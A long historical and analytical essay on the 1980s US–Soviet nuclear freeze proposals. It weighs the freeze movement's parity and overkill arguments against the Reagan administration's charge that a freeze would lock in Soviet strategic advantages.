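# The Nuclear Freeze Proposals of the 1980s and the Charge That a Freeze Locks In Disadvantage

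## What a nuclear freeze meant and which weapons it would have stopped

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop adding to their nuclear arsenals before negotiating cuts. Many Americans took it up after 1980, when Randall Forsberg, founder of a disarmament research institute in Massachusetts, wrote the memorandum "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress. Two months later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a freeze of his own. President Ronald Reagan's administration rejected both.

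In 1964 the United States formally proposed a partial freeze on strategic weapons. Moscow refused on the ground that it would hold the Soviet Union in a position of inferiority, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. When Reagan refused a freeze in 1982, he cited a Soviet "definite margin of superiority". Each government had therefore turned down a freeze because it said the other side would gain. This objection is the lock-in charge, which holds that a freeze makes permanent any advantage the other side has on the day it begins. We can't dismiss the charge as a mere excuse or accept it on a government's word, because it depends on exactly what the freeze would have stopped and what each side had at the time.

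### Numbers, new types, or everything

People used "freeze" to mean several quite different agreements. A freeze on numbers caps each side's missiles and bombers but lets both sides replace old ones with better ones. The 1972 Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) was close to this. It capped missile launchers at 1,710 for the United States and 2,348 for the Soviet Union (Lowenthal and Freedman, *Nuclear Freeze*, a 1982 briefing paper for Congress). American missiles carried more warheads at the time, which offset the smaller number of launchers. But the cap on launchers did not preserve that lead, and the Soviet Union went on to fit multiple warheads to its own missiles.

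Under a freeze on new types, each side keeps its existing models and may build more of them, but cannot introduce a new design. Brezhnev's offer of 18 May 1982 combined limits on new types with a freeze on numbers. He proposed to freeze strategic arms "quantitatively" as soon as talks began, and wanted the development of new types "either banned or restricted to the utmost". Restriction, unlike a ban, could have allowed some new types. Brezhnev also spoke of limiting modernization, not ending it, so a Soviet programme already under way might well have continued under the freeze he described.

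The American movement wanted a comprehensive freeze, a mutual halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear warheads and of the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Nobody wrote an authoritative version, as the National Academies point out. Forsberg came nearest, in her memorandum and in an article for *Scientific American* in November 1982. Her freeze would stop:

- the production of uranium-235 and plutonium for weapons
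- all nuclear weapon tests and the assembly of warheads
- the testing, production and deployment of every missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead
- new types of aircraft designed mainly for nuclear delivery, and additional aircraft of existing types

The prohibitions support one another. If the two sides banned only deployment, either could stockpile finished missiles and field them quickly after leaving the agreement, which arms controllers call breakout. The ban on production prevents this. The ban on testing keeps designers from making significant advances in a weapon, because they cannot try it.

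Forsberg's freeze let both sides maintain their existing forces. They could repair a missile or replace it with another of the same type, and could replace submarines one for one if the new boats carried only existing missiles. Some reactor capacity would have to keep running, because warheads contain tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years and must be replenished. Aircraft that carry both conventional and nuclear bombs were harder to deal with. The proposals for them ranged from building only conventional versions to leaving the aircraft out of the freeze and controlling the warheads. Her freeze did not cover conventional air defences or anti-submarine forces, which one side could use to weaken the other's frozen bombers and submarines. The version that the House of Representatives passed in May 1983 did include air defences and threats to missile submarines.

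Kennedy and Hatfield were vaguer. They wanted the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a mutual and verifiable freeze, which, read literally, means negotiating one rather than stopping on a given date. The weapons stopped by such a freeze would have depended on how long the talks took, so any list of them, including the one here, has to assume that something like Forsberg's terms took effect around 1982.

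### The weapons and the ways of measuring them

Strategic weapons are those that can reach the other side's homeland, and both countries had three means of delivering them. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stood mostly in hardened underground silos. They were fast and accurate, but the enemy knew where the silos were. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) were less effective against hardened targets but much harder to find. In *United States/Soviet Military Balance*, a briefing paper updated in January 1982, Collins and Severns (1978) judged both sides' SLBMs still safe at sea. Bombers took hours to arrive and had to get through air defences, so they were poor weapons for a surprise attack.

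One missile could carry several warheads, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), and send each to a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, came in versions that carried from one 20-megaton warhead (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT) to ten smaller ones. Analysts therefore cared about throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry, because it roughly indicates how many warheads the missile can hold or how large they can be, and because a country with throw-weight to spare can add warheads later.

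Throw-weight is crude, however, because it leaves out accuracy. IISS (1982), the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, set out two finer measures in that year's edition of its yearbook, *The Military Balance*. The first, equivalent megatonnage, suits large targets such as cities. It raises each warhead's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, because a weapon ten times as powerful does not destroy ten times as much. A 200-kiloton warhead thus counts as 0.34. The second, counter-military potential, suits small hard targets such as silos:

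CMP = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Here Y is the yield and CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads are expected to fall. Halving the CEP quadruples the score, a gain that would otherwise require eight times the yield. Accuracy is also the quantity outsiders know least well. IISS put the possible error in estimating it at up to 50 per cent either way. Because the formula squares the CEP, the true score could be less than half the calculated one or four times as high.

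Weapons with a high score of this kind give their owner counterforce, the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they are launched. *President Reagan's START Proposal* (Tinajero, 1982) assumes that an attacker needs two accurate warheads per silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. The United States had 1,052 ICBMs in silos, so a Soviet attack on all of them would use about 2,100 of the roughly 5,500 warheads on Soviet ICBMs. An American attack on the 1,398 Soviet silos would need about 2,800 warheads, but American ICBMs carried only 2,152. Those who took this gap seriously spoke of a window of vulnerability, the period in which US land-based missiles were open to a Soviet first strike. The calculation assumes that every warhead is accurate enough to destroy a silo, and it leaves out American submarines and bombers.

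### The forces in 1982

The table is based on Wrenn (1982), *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*, a briefing paper for Congress updated on 8 December 1982. Wrenn gives some of the figures directly. The missile totals were calculated by adding a proposed ceiling to the cuts Wrenn says each side would need to reach it, and the Soviet submarine warheads were found by subtraction.

| Ballistic missile forces, late 1982 | United States | Soviet Union |
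|---|---|---|
| Missiles, land and sea | 1,596 | 2,348 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 2,152 | 5,500 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | 5,300 | about 1,900 |
| All missile warheads | 7,452 | about 7,400 |
| Throw-weight | about 4 million lb | about 11 million lb |

The two countries had almost the same number of missile warheads but based them in nearly opposite ways. The United States had about seven in ten of its warheads at sea, while the Soviet Union had about three in four on land, on large missiles with correspondingly high throw-weight. In one place, Wrenn gives 4 million pounds as the throw-weight of American ICBMs alone. That figure fits better as the total for all American missiles, because the Congressional Research Service (1982) had calculated in June that American ICBMs had a throw-weight of 2.2 million pounds and Soviet ICBMs 9.95 million.

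His paper does not break the missile totals down by type. IISS counted 1,052 American ICBMs and 520 American submarine missiles for July 1982, slightly fewer in total than Wrenn counted. Tinajero's Soviet figures add up to 1,398 ICBMs and 950 submarine missiles.

The table also omits bombers. The United States had 316 B-52s and 60 smaller FB-111As in service. An undated American briefing chart in the Reagan Library gives the Soviet Union 156 bombers and lists 100 Backfires separately, because there was no agreement on whether the Backfire, which could reach the United States only with difficulty, was a strategic weapon. By 1984 a British minister was giving Parliament a Soviet total of 375, according to Hansard's *Strategic Weapons*, and the treatment of the Backfire probably accounts for most of the difference. Much of the dispute over which side was ahead was about which numbers to use.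 When IISS included bombs and bomber-carried missiles, it estimated about 9,300 American warheads to 7,300 Soviet, but the Soviet Union led by roughly 1.6 to 1 in equivalent megatonnage.

### What would have stopped

Most of the American programmes that a freeze would have stopped came from the plan for strategic forces that Reagan announced on 2 October 1981. Its centrepiece was the MX, a new ICBM that would probably carry ten warheads. Reagan wanted 100 of them, with the first due in 1986, but had not decided where to put them. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9–0 to withhold money for building the missile and placing it in silos until he did. He chose "Dense Pack" on 22 November, a cluster of silos so close together that incoming Soviet warheads would, in theory, destroy one another.

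The Trident II submarine missile was further off. It was meant to be more accurate than earlier submarine missiles, but soon after Reagan's announcement, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Military Power* described it as still in preliminary design with no firm schedule. Tinajero assumed it would be ready in 1989. Its predecessor, Trident I, was already in use. By July 1982 twelve older submarines and the first of the new Ohio class carried it, and a freeze would have interrupted the conversion of eight more.

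President Jimmy Carter had cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in 1977 and planned to arm old B-52s with cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly to their targets within the atmosphere. Reagan revived the bomber and kept the missiles, and by mid-1982 the Air Force had 100 B-1Bs on order. The Stealth bomber, designed to evade radar, was at an earlier stage. Air-launched cruise missiles were the closest to entering service. The first squadron of 14 B-52Gs had almost finished its conversion, with 90 more B-52Gs and possibly 96 B-52Hs to follow. The Navy was still testing its own cruise missile, the Tomahawk. For Europe, the United States had ordered the Pershing II ballistic missile and a ground-launched cruise missile but had not yet deployed either. The National Academies also list the Midgetman, a small ICBM, but the administration did not take it up until 1983.

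Lowenthal and Freedman estimated that a freeze would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion the administration requested for strategic forces in fiscal year 1983.

The Soviet weapons a freeze would have stopped are harder to list, because the Soviet government published little and most of the available detail comes from American officials who were arguing for a larger defence budget. They described a force whose newest generation was largely in place. In the preceding ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new ICBMs (the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19), the Delta and Typhoon submarines, and the Backfire. A freeze would have left these weapons in place but stopped further production and any new weapons that would have followed.

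The Soviet Union was certainly developing successors to its existing weapons. On 6 December 1982 its defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, warned that it was prepared to deploy a new ICBM equivalent to the MX. By 1985 the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* reported test firings of a mobile generation of ICBMs, as well as a new Delta IV submarine with its own new missile and two more bombers, the Bear H and the Blackjack. An earlier US government summary in the Reagan Library described the Blackjack as larger than the B-1. It also reported that cruise missiles with ranges above 1,600 kilometres were in flight tests, and that a second Typhoon submarine had been launched after the first had test-fired its missiles. The Typhoon would have been hard to classify under Forsberg's rules, which allowed a new submarine only if it carried an existing missile. The American name for the Typhoon's missile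 was still SS-NX-20, with the X marking a weapon in development, so negotiators would have had to decide whether it counted as an existing missile.

### Where arms control stood

The existing agreements did little to limit any of this. Of the two SALT I accords, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted each country to one missile-defence system, remained in force. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles had expired before negotiators finished its successor, SALT II, although both governments said they would go on observing the expired agreement. SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited each side to 2,250 launchers, set lower limits on missiles carrying MIRVs, and placed some restrictions on improving weapons. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off considering the treaty, and the Senate never took it up again. Reagan had called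 it "fatally flawed". His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told senators on 11 May 1982 that the administration considered it dead. On 31 May, however, Reagan promised not to undercut existing agreements, including the unratified SALT II, so long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

Talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe (the INF talks) had begun in late 1981. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which covered strategic weapons, did not open until 29 June 1982 in Geneva, three years after SALT II was signed. Lowenthal and Freedman think this delay left a gap that supporters of the freeze set out to fill. To Wrenn, the popular movements in Europe and America also appeared to have played a significant part in getting the administration to negotiate sooner than it had intended.

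## The freeze movement's case: stop while the two sides are equal

Randall Forsberg argued for a freeze on the grounds that by 1980 the two superpowers had reached parity, a rough overall balance in which each side's leads offset the other's, and that the weapons they were about to build would upset it. If she was right about the balance, a freeze would not have locked in a disadvantage, because neither side had an overall advantage.

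### Why she asked both sides to stop

Forsberg had been an editor at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and was studying for a doctorate at MIT when she wrote the proposal. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Wittner traces the proposal to talks Forsberg had been giving to peace groups since 1975. In mid-1979 she suggested that the groups unite behind two goals, a nuclear freeze and a "nonintervention regime". She had dropped the second by December, when she addressed the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear organisation. Its main backers, among them the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, were already campaigning for the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. Forsberg told them that if they called for both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people" would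 agree with them.

Her main reason was to give the goal wide appeal. It had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. The change also meant that critics could no longer object, as they could to a unilateral moratorium, that the side still building would pull ahead, and instead had to show that one side was ahead already.

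European campaigners took a different approach. In April 1980, the same month that Forsberg and three peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a British-led group launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament. The appeal, which appears in the Wilson Center's document collection *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009), asked Moscow to stop producing the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, and Washington not to deploy its new missiles in Europe. But the historian E. P. Thompson, writing for the same campaign, wanted each national movement to make unilateral demands on its own government, whatever the effect on diplomatic bargaining. He expected critics to complain that every success would help the other bloc, and he told campaigners to disregard them, whereas Forsberg had designed her proposal to avoid that complaint.

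### From parity to a halt

Forsberg's first premise did not require the two arsenals to match weapon for weapon. As the National Academies summarize the case, supporters conceded that the Soviet Union had more missiles, and more and larger ICBMs. But they pointed to the American lead in total warheads, in the number and payload of intercontinental bombers, and in cruise missiles, and concluded that the two countries were closer to parity than at any time since the Second World War. When the administration claimed in 1982 that the Soviet Union was ahead, Forsberg called its response "selective to the point of distortion", according to The Texas Observer (1982), because each country led in some weapons and trailed in others. A year earlier, the American Friends Service Committee's *Questions and Answers on the Soviet Threat and National Security* (1981) had listed "Aren't the Russians building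 up their military faster than the U.S.?" among the questions campaigners should expect.

The second premise was that both sides would build the next generation of weapons for counterforce. Supporters cited the MX, the Trident II and the Pershing II. The Christian Science Monitor's *The best point about the freeze* describes a similar shift in strategy since the early 1970s, towards preparing to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed, which President Carter made official in Presidential Directive 59.

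Forsberg thought such weapons would push leaders to fire early. With two warheads aimed at each silo, 100 MX missiles carrying ten warheads each could threaten 500 Soviet silos, more than a third of the 1982 total. Yet an MX in a silo would also be a tempting target, since two Soviet warheads could destroy ten American ones. Either side would therefore gain by firing first and might lose much of its land-based force if it waited. Soviet leaders had more to lose by waiting, because most of their warheads were on land.

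A government in that position can adopt launch-on-warning, which means firing its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before the incoming warheads land. A false alarm could then start a war. This danger was central to Forsberg's argument in Scientific American's *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*. A report that Carter sent to Congress in 1980 also warned about launch-on-warning, calling it possibly the cheapest Soviet response to counterforce weapons but "the most potentially destabilizing and dangerous". Feiveson and von Hippel, two Princeton researchers who favoured the freeze, quoted the report in a January 1983 article, where they noted that Reagan had counterforce weapons in mind when he rejected the freeze.

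She concluded that both sides should stop before either deployed the new weapons, and that they should stop testing as well as deployment. Supporters expected a ban on missile tests to block new designs and also to gradually reduce each government's confidence in the counterforce ability of the missiles it already had. That would matter much more to an attacker than to a defender, because a first strike on silos works only if nearly every missile performs as designed, while retaliation against cities needs far less precision. A freeze would therefore have made any Soviet counterforce lead less usable over time rather than preserving it at full strength. But supporters claimed only a gradual effect, and American silos would have remained exposed in the meantime.

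Reductions would follow the freeze. Senator Hatfield compared the arms race to a freight train, which has to stop before it can go into reverse. His resolution with Senator Kennedy proposed cutting both arsenals by an annual percentage or by some equally effective means.

### The overkill argument

Supporters had a second answer to the lock-in charge that did not depend on parity. Both countries had many times the number of weapons needed to destroy the other's cities and society, which supporters called overkill. Hatfield told *U.S. News & World Report* in April 1982 that nuclear superiority was a "meaningless term" in such an age, and that two American submarines could destroy every major Soviet city. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*, a collection of press articles for the public, includes the interview. In the same collection, an organiser at the Union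 of Concerned Scientists describes two children standing knee-deep in gasoline, one with ten matches and the other with eight, each refusing to feel safe without more.

Freeze supporters reasoned that a nuclear arsenal deters by threatening retaliation. Once each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, a few hundred extra warheads are of no use to either. Even if a freeze made a Soviet lead permanent, the lead would be worthless. *A perilous sense of security* likewise treats the relative strength of the two sides as unimportant when both arsenals are so large.

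Even an arsenal that could destroy an enemy ten times over deters only if enough of it would survive a first attack. Supporters therefore had to show that the United States could still retaliate under a freeze, even though Forsberg's terms let the Soviet Union keep improving its air defences and anti-submarine forces. They argued that missiles would get through as long as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty held, that jamming would help existing bombers past air defences, and that no Soviet programme threatened American submarines. The last point mattered most. If only half of the American submarine warheads were at sea, about 2,650 would have survived the loss of every silo, bomber base and port.

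Taken literally, though, the overkill argument implies that the United States could have stopped alone, since differences in numbers would not matter. One of the public figures whom *Time* interviewed in March 1982 argued that both deterrents were secure enough for either leader to declare a unilateral freeze and challenge the other to join. The Union of Concerned Scientists' more limited *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* started from "essential equality" between the two forces and recommended American initiatives as well as agreements. One such initiative was to halt underground tests, and to maintain the halt only if Moscow soon followed. Forsberg kept the freeze bilateral because she doubted that most Americans would support anything else.

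### How far the public agreed

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, had drawn up a plan for 1980 to 1984. They would win over the peace groups, then the major interest groups, then the wider public, before taking the freeze into electoral politics. But the freeze reached the ballot sooner than planned, in the November 1980 elections in which Reagan won the presidency, when voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a freeze resolution by 59 per cent to 41. In March 1981 a national conference of peace groups in Washington agreed to make the freeze their common strategy.

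The campaign then spread quickly. By late March 1982, *Time* counted resolutions from 257 New England town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures. A few months later, 125 city councils and one or both legislative chambers in 12 states had endorsed the freeze. The national office in St Louis claimed 20,000 volunteers. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which lectured on the medical effects of a nuclear explosion, had grown from ten doctors to 11,000 in about three years. Even in South Dakota, which had 150 missile sites, eight city councils passed resolutions.

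On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, freeze supporters rallied in New York. In March, organisers had hoped for more than 200,000 people. Weiner Public (2025) puts the crowd at more than a million, but it is an opinion piece calling for a new freeze campaign, so the figure is probably rough. That November, freeze resolutions passed on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared. According to Feiveson and von Hippel, the states and cities that passed them held a third of the country's population. The measures did not bind the federal government. California's, for example, required the governor to advise the president to propose a freeze.

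Opinion polls showed similar majorities. In an AP/NBC poll of April 1982, 74 per cent of respondents supported a bilateral, verifiable freeze and 18 per cent opposed it. A *New York Times*/CBS poll that year found 72 per cent in favour, but only 30 per cent still wanted a freeze if it might leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger.

The second result suggests that the overkill argument had not persuaded most of the freeze's supporters. Anyone who accepted it should have been unmoved by a small Soviet lead, but such a lead mattered to more than half of them. Their support depended on parity, as Forsberg had guessed it would. Barnet (1983), who favoured arms agreements, held that the first requirement of such an agreement was that it make both sides feel more secure. By that standard, Americans had to believe that a Soviet lead was militarily useless or did not exist, even if it was in fact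 useless.

### Keeping the frozen forces working

A ballot measure could state the freeze in a sentence, but Forsberg also had to explain how two governments would maintain thousands of ageing weapons that they could no longer replace with new models. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* identified the belief that deterrence is immoral as the first assumption behind the freeze proposals. Some supporters did believe this, but Forsberg's proposal did not depend on it, since it would have kept both deterrents in working order until the two sides agreed to reduce them.

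Repair and like-for-like replacement of aircraft looked manageable. The Air Force had received its last B-52s, the G and H models, between 1960 and 1962 and expected them to serve through the 1990s. Mechanics were taking some parts from retired B-52s, and if those ran out, manufacturers could open new production lines. Technicians could keep missiles working by replacing guidance units and computers.

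Guidance units are a hard case, however, because they largely determine a missile's accuracy. A better unit could turn an old missile into a counterforce weapon with no visible change on the outside. Supporters insisted on a clear line between maintenance and modernization. The ban on flight tests would have helped enforce that line, since engineers could not have confirmed that an improved unit worked.

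Her rule for submarines would have let the United States keep replacing old boats but not arm the new ones with Trident II missiles.

The tritium in warheads has a half-life of about 12 years, so without fresh supplies a warhead would have about 75 per cent of its tritium after five years and about 56 per cent after ten. Weapons would have gone out of service as their tritium decayed. Forsberg wanted the two governments to decide which weapons to retire and when, so her terms kept some reactors running, under safeguards, to supply tritium.

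A freeze was harder to apply to aircraft and cruise missiles that had both nuclear and conventional roles. The Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race favoured building only conventional versions, but inspectors would then have to confirm that a new aircraft could not carry a nuclear bomb. Supporters also considered allowing one-for-one replacement.

Movement leaders thought that forces could last five to ten years on these terms without real difficulty, and that 20 or 30 years was manageable. They admitted that maintaining the forces might be harder politically than technically, depending on which weapons were ageing and how soon reductions came.

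### The doubts of SALT's supporters

Leading supporters of the SALT process split over the freeze. Several argued that a freeze would take years to negotiate and would draw attention from SALT II, which the two governments had already signed. Cyrus Vance, Carter's former secretary of state, urged a quick return to that treaty and thought Moscow would accept cuts below its limits. SALT II also had the advantage of requiring some reductions at once, whereas a freeze would have required none until a second round of talks succeeded. With 2,348 missiles and about 156 bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to retire roughly 250 launchers to reach the treaty's ceiling of 2,250.

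Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who had worked on nuclear proliferation at the State Department, agreed with Forsberg that the type of weapon, not the number, mattered in a crisis. But he objected that a freeze could leave both countries with destabilizing weapons and forbid them to replace these with safer ones. If the MX would put dangerous pressure on Soviet leaders, the SS-18 was already putting the same pressure on American leaders. A freeze would keep these large Soviet missiles, which threatened American silos, and prevent the United States from moving to small missiles with one warhead each, which would be poor targets.

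The movement replied that exceptions for stabilizing weapons would keep the arms race going. Each government would describe its own new missile as stabilizing, and a limit on some weapons would shift the competition to the rest, as happened when the Soviet Union added multiple warheads to its missiles under SALT I. This is an argument against partial limits, but a freeze would still have left the SS-18s in place. To remove them, the movement had to rely on later reductions and the slow effect of the test ban.

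Supporters also denied that a freeze would take so long to negotiate. They pointed out that Moscow had endorsed the idea and that negotiators had already settled many of its elements in the SALT II and test-ban talks. They added that a total ban needs fewer definitions than a limited one, which must carefully describe every permitted activity. This is plausible for new missiles and warhead tests, but much less so for repairs, tritium and dual-role aircraft, where Forsberg's own rules permitted a good deal. The details were still unsettled in November 1982, when the Federation of American Scientists (1982) held a hearing on what could realistically be frozen, when, and how.

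The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (April 1982) argued that a freeze would help preserve SALT II, because neither government had much reason to break the treaty's limits with a complete halt in prospect. The freeze's simplicity was also a political argument for it. An organiser for SANE, an older disarmament group, said the SALT II debate had been so technical that most citizens left it to the experts. The physicist Lewis, in *The freeze—deep or shallow?*, saw danger in that simplicity. He compared the freeze to laetrile, a quack cancer remedy that does little harm unless the patient takes it in place of treatment.

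Some SALT supporters shared these doubts but endorsed the freeze anyway to press the administration to resume talks, since a popular proposal could do that even if it was not negotiable. Others backed it while proposing partial freezes that they thought diplomats could conclude. Forsberg still meant a complete halt, but by the summer of 1982 many of the voters and politicians who supported a freeze had a more limited one in mind.

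## The Reagan administration's case: a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages

On 31 March 1982, three weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Helen Thomas of United Press International put much of the freeze movement's argument to President Reagan at a news conference. She said each country led in some weapons and the United States could retaliate massively, and asked why they should not freeze now and "carry on to reductions". According to the Reagan Library transcript (1982), Reagan replied that "on balance" the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority". He said a freeze would be disadvantageous, "in fact even dangerous", and would leave Moscow with no incentive to negotiate reductions.

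### From superiority to blackmail

Another reporter asked whether the Soviet Union could now launch an attack that the United States could not answer. Reagan said that some retaliation would be possible, but the Soviets' "great edge" was that they could "absorb our retaliatory blow and hit us again". He seems to have been thinking of the missiles the Soviets would have left after striking first. By the 1982 figures, a Soviet attack on every American silo would have left about 3,400 Soviet ICBM warheads unused. The president would still have had his submarines, but their missiles were ill suited to destroying silos. He could have attacked Soviet cities, knowing that the remaining Soviet missiles could then destroy American cities, or he could have held back.

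When Brezhnev offered his freeze in May, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, warned that a freeze might tempt the Soviet Union to try nuclear blackmail or even a first strike, according to the National Academies. If both governments believed that the United States would fare worse in a nuclear war, a Soviet threat alone might make an American president give way in a crisis, for example over Western Europe.

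This reasoning also gave the administration an answer to the overkill argument. *Address by Secretary of State Haig* argued that possessing nuclear weapons does not guarantee deterrence, because societies have risked total destruction when the prize was great enough. Haig said an aggressor must know beforehand that he cannot gain a military advantage. Jeffrey Barlow of the conservative Heritage Foundation added that the United States planned to launch its strategic missiles only after a Soviet first strike, when it could expect to have lost most of its ICBMs, almost half its missile submarines and a majority of its bombers. Barlow was right that only the surviving weapons count. But by his own estimate more than half the submarines would survive, so the real disagreement was over whether the power to destroy cities was enough to deter an attack, as freeze supporters believed and Haig denied.

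Reagan's claim of Soviet superiority went well beyond anything his recent predecessors had said. Some nuclear experts told reporters he was wrong, and others thought admitting weakness would only encourage Moscow, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*. The next morning Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, said the president had meant that "the Soviets have the momentum and we are worried about the trends".

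Burt's version makes a weaker case against a freeze, because a country can have momentum without being ahead, and a mutual halt to production would stop that momentum. To use Soviet momentum as an objection, the administration had to show either that the Soviet Union was already ahead or that its momentum was in weapons the freeze would not cover.

On 5 April Reagan returned to the stronger claim. He called the 300 Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Europe, with their 900 warheads, "the greatest proof of a superiority", according to a transcript at the Reagan Library (1982). Those missiles were good evidence of a Soviet lead in Europe, but not of which country was ahead in strategic forces, the subject of the window of vulnerability argument.

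The White House responded to Brezhnev's 18 May freeze proposal before it had studied his speech in detail. In *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on Strategic Arms Reduction Talks*, Speakes said a freeze would "codify existing Soviet military advantages" and take away Moscow's reason to accept substantial cuts. Weinberger made the same case at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco in October, two weeks before Californians voted on the freeze. He said the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than the United States and would never negotiate them away once a freeze had secured its advantage (Reuters, 1982). Counting only strategic warheads, however, the IISS estimated that the United States had more that year.

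### Five claims inside one phrase

Reagan and his officials usually made several objections at once. In a speech of 8 March 1983, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes, Reagan called the freeze "a very dangerous fraud". It would reward the Soviet build-up, he said, prevent overdue modernization, remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate seriously, and leave "our aging forces increasingly vulnerable". People who said that a freeze would "lock in" a Soviet advantage could mean any of these:

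- The Soviet Union is ahead, and a freeze would keep it ahead.
- American weapons are older, so the United States would feel the ban on new ones sooner.
- American bombers and submarines would become easier to stop, because a freeze would let Soviet air defences and anti-submarine forces go on improving.
- A Soviet government content with the frozen balance would have no reason to accept cuts.
- The United States, as an open society, would keep the agreement, while the Soviet Union might not.

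Strictly, the lock-in charge is only the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it ahead. If it was not ahead in 1982, the argument about lost incentives is also much weaker. The objections about old weapons, improving defences and cheating would still have mattered even if the two arsenals had been exactly equal when the freeze began.

Barlow made the fullest public case that the Soviet Union was already ahead, citing ratios from 1.63 to 1 in launchers to 4 to 1 in equivalent megatonnage, though he conceded that the United States led by 1.2 to 1 in warheads. His launcher count depends heavily on bombers. He gave the Soviet Union 835, including medium-range aircraft, which is more than three times the number on the American briefing chart even when the chart's Backfires are added. By March 1983 Weinberger was telling reporters that the United States had begun to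 catch up, according to Papers Past's *U.S. catching up*. Senator Kennedy accused him of timing "classic scaremongering" to coincide with the votes on the defence budget and the freeze.

The administration based its claim about the age of the two arsenals on what each country had built in the 1970s. In a speech reproduced by RRCHNM, an online history collection, Reagan said that the Soviet Union had built over 60 new missile submarines while the United States withdrew ten from strategic missions, and that the United States had deployed no new long-range bomber since the B-52. On bargaining, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had begun to discuss its missiles in Europe only after NATO decided to deploy its own. To support its doubts about Soviet compliance, the administration cited suspected violations of SALT II and other agreements.

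### How a freeze could make the balance worse

In most versions of the lock-in charge, a freeze would preserve any existing gap. Under the argument from unfrozen defences, the gap would widen every year, and one would open even if none had existed at the start.

Start with the number of American warheads that would reach their targets after a Soviet first strike. For each part of the force, this is:

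warheads arriving = N × s × p

To calculate the size of an American retaliation, multiply the number of warheads the United States owns (N) by the share that survives a Soviet attack (s) and the share of survivors that gets through Soviet defences (p), then add the results for ICBMs, submarines and bombers. A comprehensive freeze holds N constant on both sides. Critics objected that it would let the Soviet Union keep reducing s and p while forbidding most of the American programmes meant to raise them.

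For bombers, the danger was that fewer would reach their targets. Forsberg's terms did not cover conventional air defences, so Soviet engineers could have kept improving their radars, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles while the American aircraft stayed the same. The Air Force planned to respond with air-launched cruise missiles, which would let a B-52 attack without flying into the defences, and with the B-1 and Stealth bombers. A freeze would have stopped all three programmes.

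For submarines, the concern was a fall in survivability. The Navy wanted Trident II partly because its longer range would let submarines hide in a much larger area of ocean. Under a freeze, they would have been limited to the waters their existing missiles allowed, while Soviet anti-submarine forces got better at searching those waters. Each submarine lost would also have taken many warheads with it, since some 5,300 warheads on about 32 submarines meant an average of around 165 per boat.

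The United States could not have made up the difference with land-based missiles. Its silos were already vulnerable to accurate Soviet ICBMs, and a freeze would have left those ICBMs in place while preventing the United States from building a land-based missile that was harder to destroy.

A freeze would have left both countries free to improve their air defences and anti-submarine forces, but this would have favoured the Soviet Union. Most Soviet missile warheads were on ICBMs, which these forces cannot stop, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted the missile defences that might have. The United States depended on submarines and bombers, which air defences and anti-submarine forces were built to find and destroy.

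The movement replied, based on the technology then foreseeable, that jamming would help bombers get through and that no Soviet programme threatened the submarines. Submarines would have carried far more of the surviving warheads than bombers. If about 1,850 American warheads were on bombers and a third of the aircraft escaped a surprise attack, about 600 warheads would have been in the air. Even if Soviet air defences had stopped all of them, about 2,650 warheads would have remained at sea. The loss would have been worse than the number of warheads indicates, because bombers could attack hardened targets that submarine missiles could not reliably destroy, but the United States would not have been disarmed.

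The prediction that a freeze would endanger the whole American nuclear force depended on a Soviet breakthrough against submarines. Many critics accepted that the threat to submarines was not yet great and said only that nobody could rule out major improvements later. The administration's supporters went further and expected a threat to all three parts of the American force in the foreseeable future. They were right that a frozen force would become more vulnerable as unfrozen defences improved, but they had much less evidence about how quickly this would happen. A five-year freeze followed by reductions would have carried little of this risk. The movement's leaders also thought a freeze of 20 or 30 years would be manageable, but their confidence about Soviet anti-submarine technology is much harder to justify over that period.

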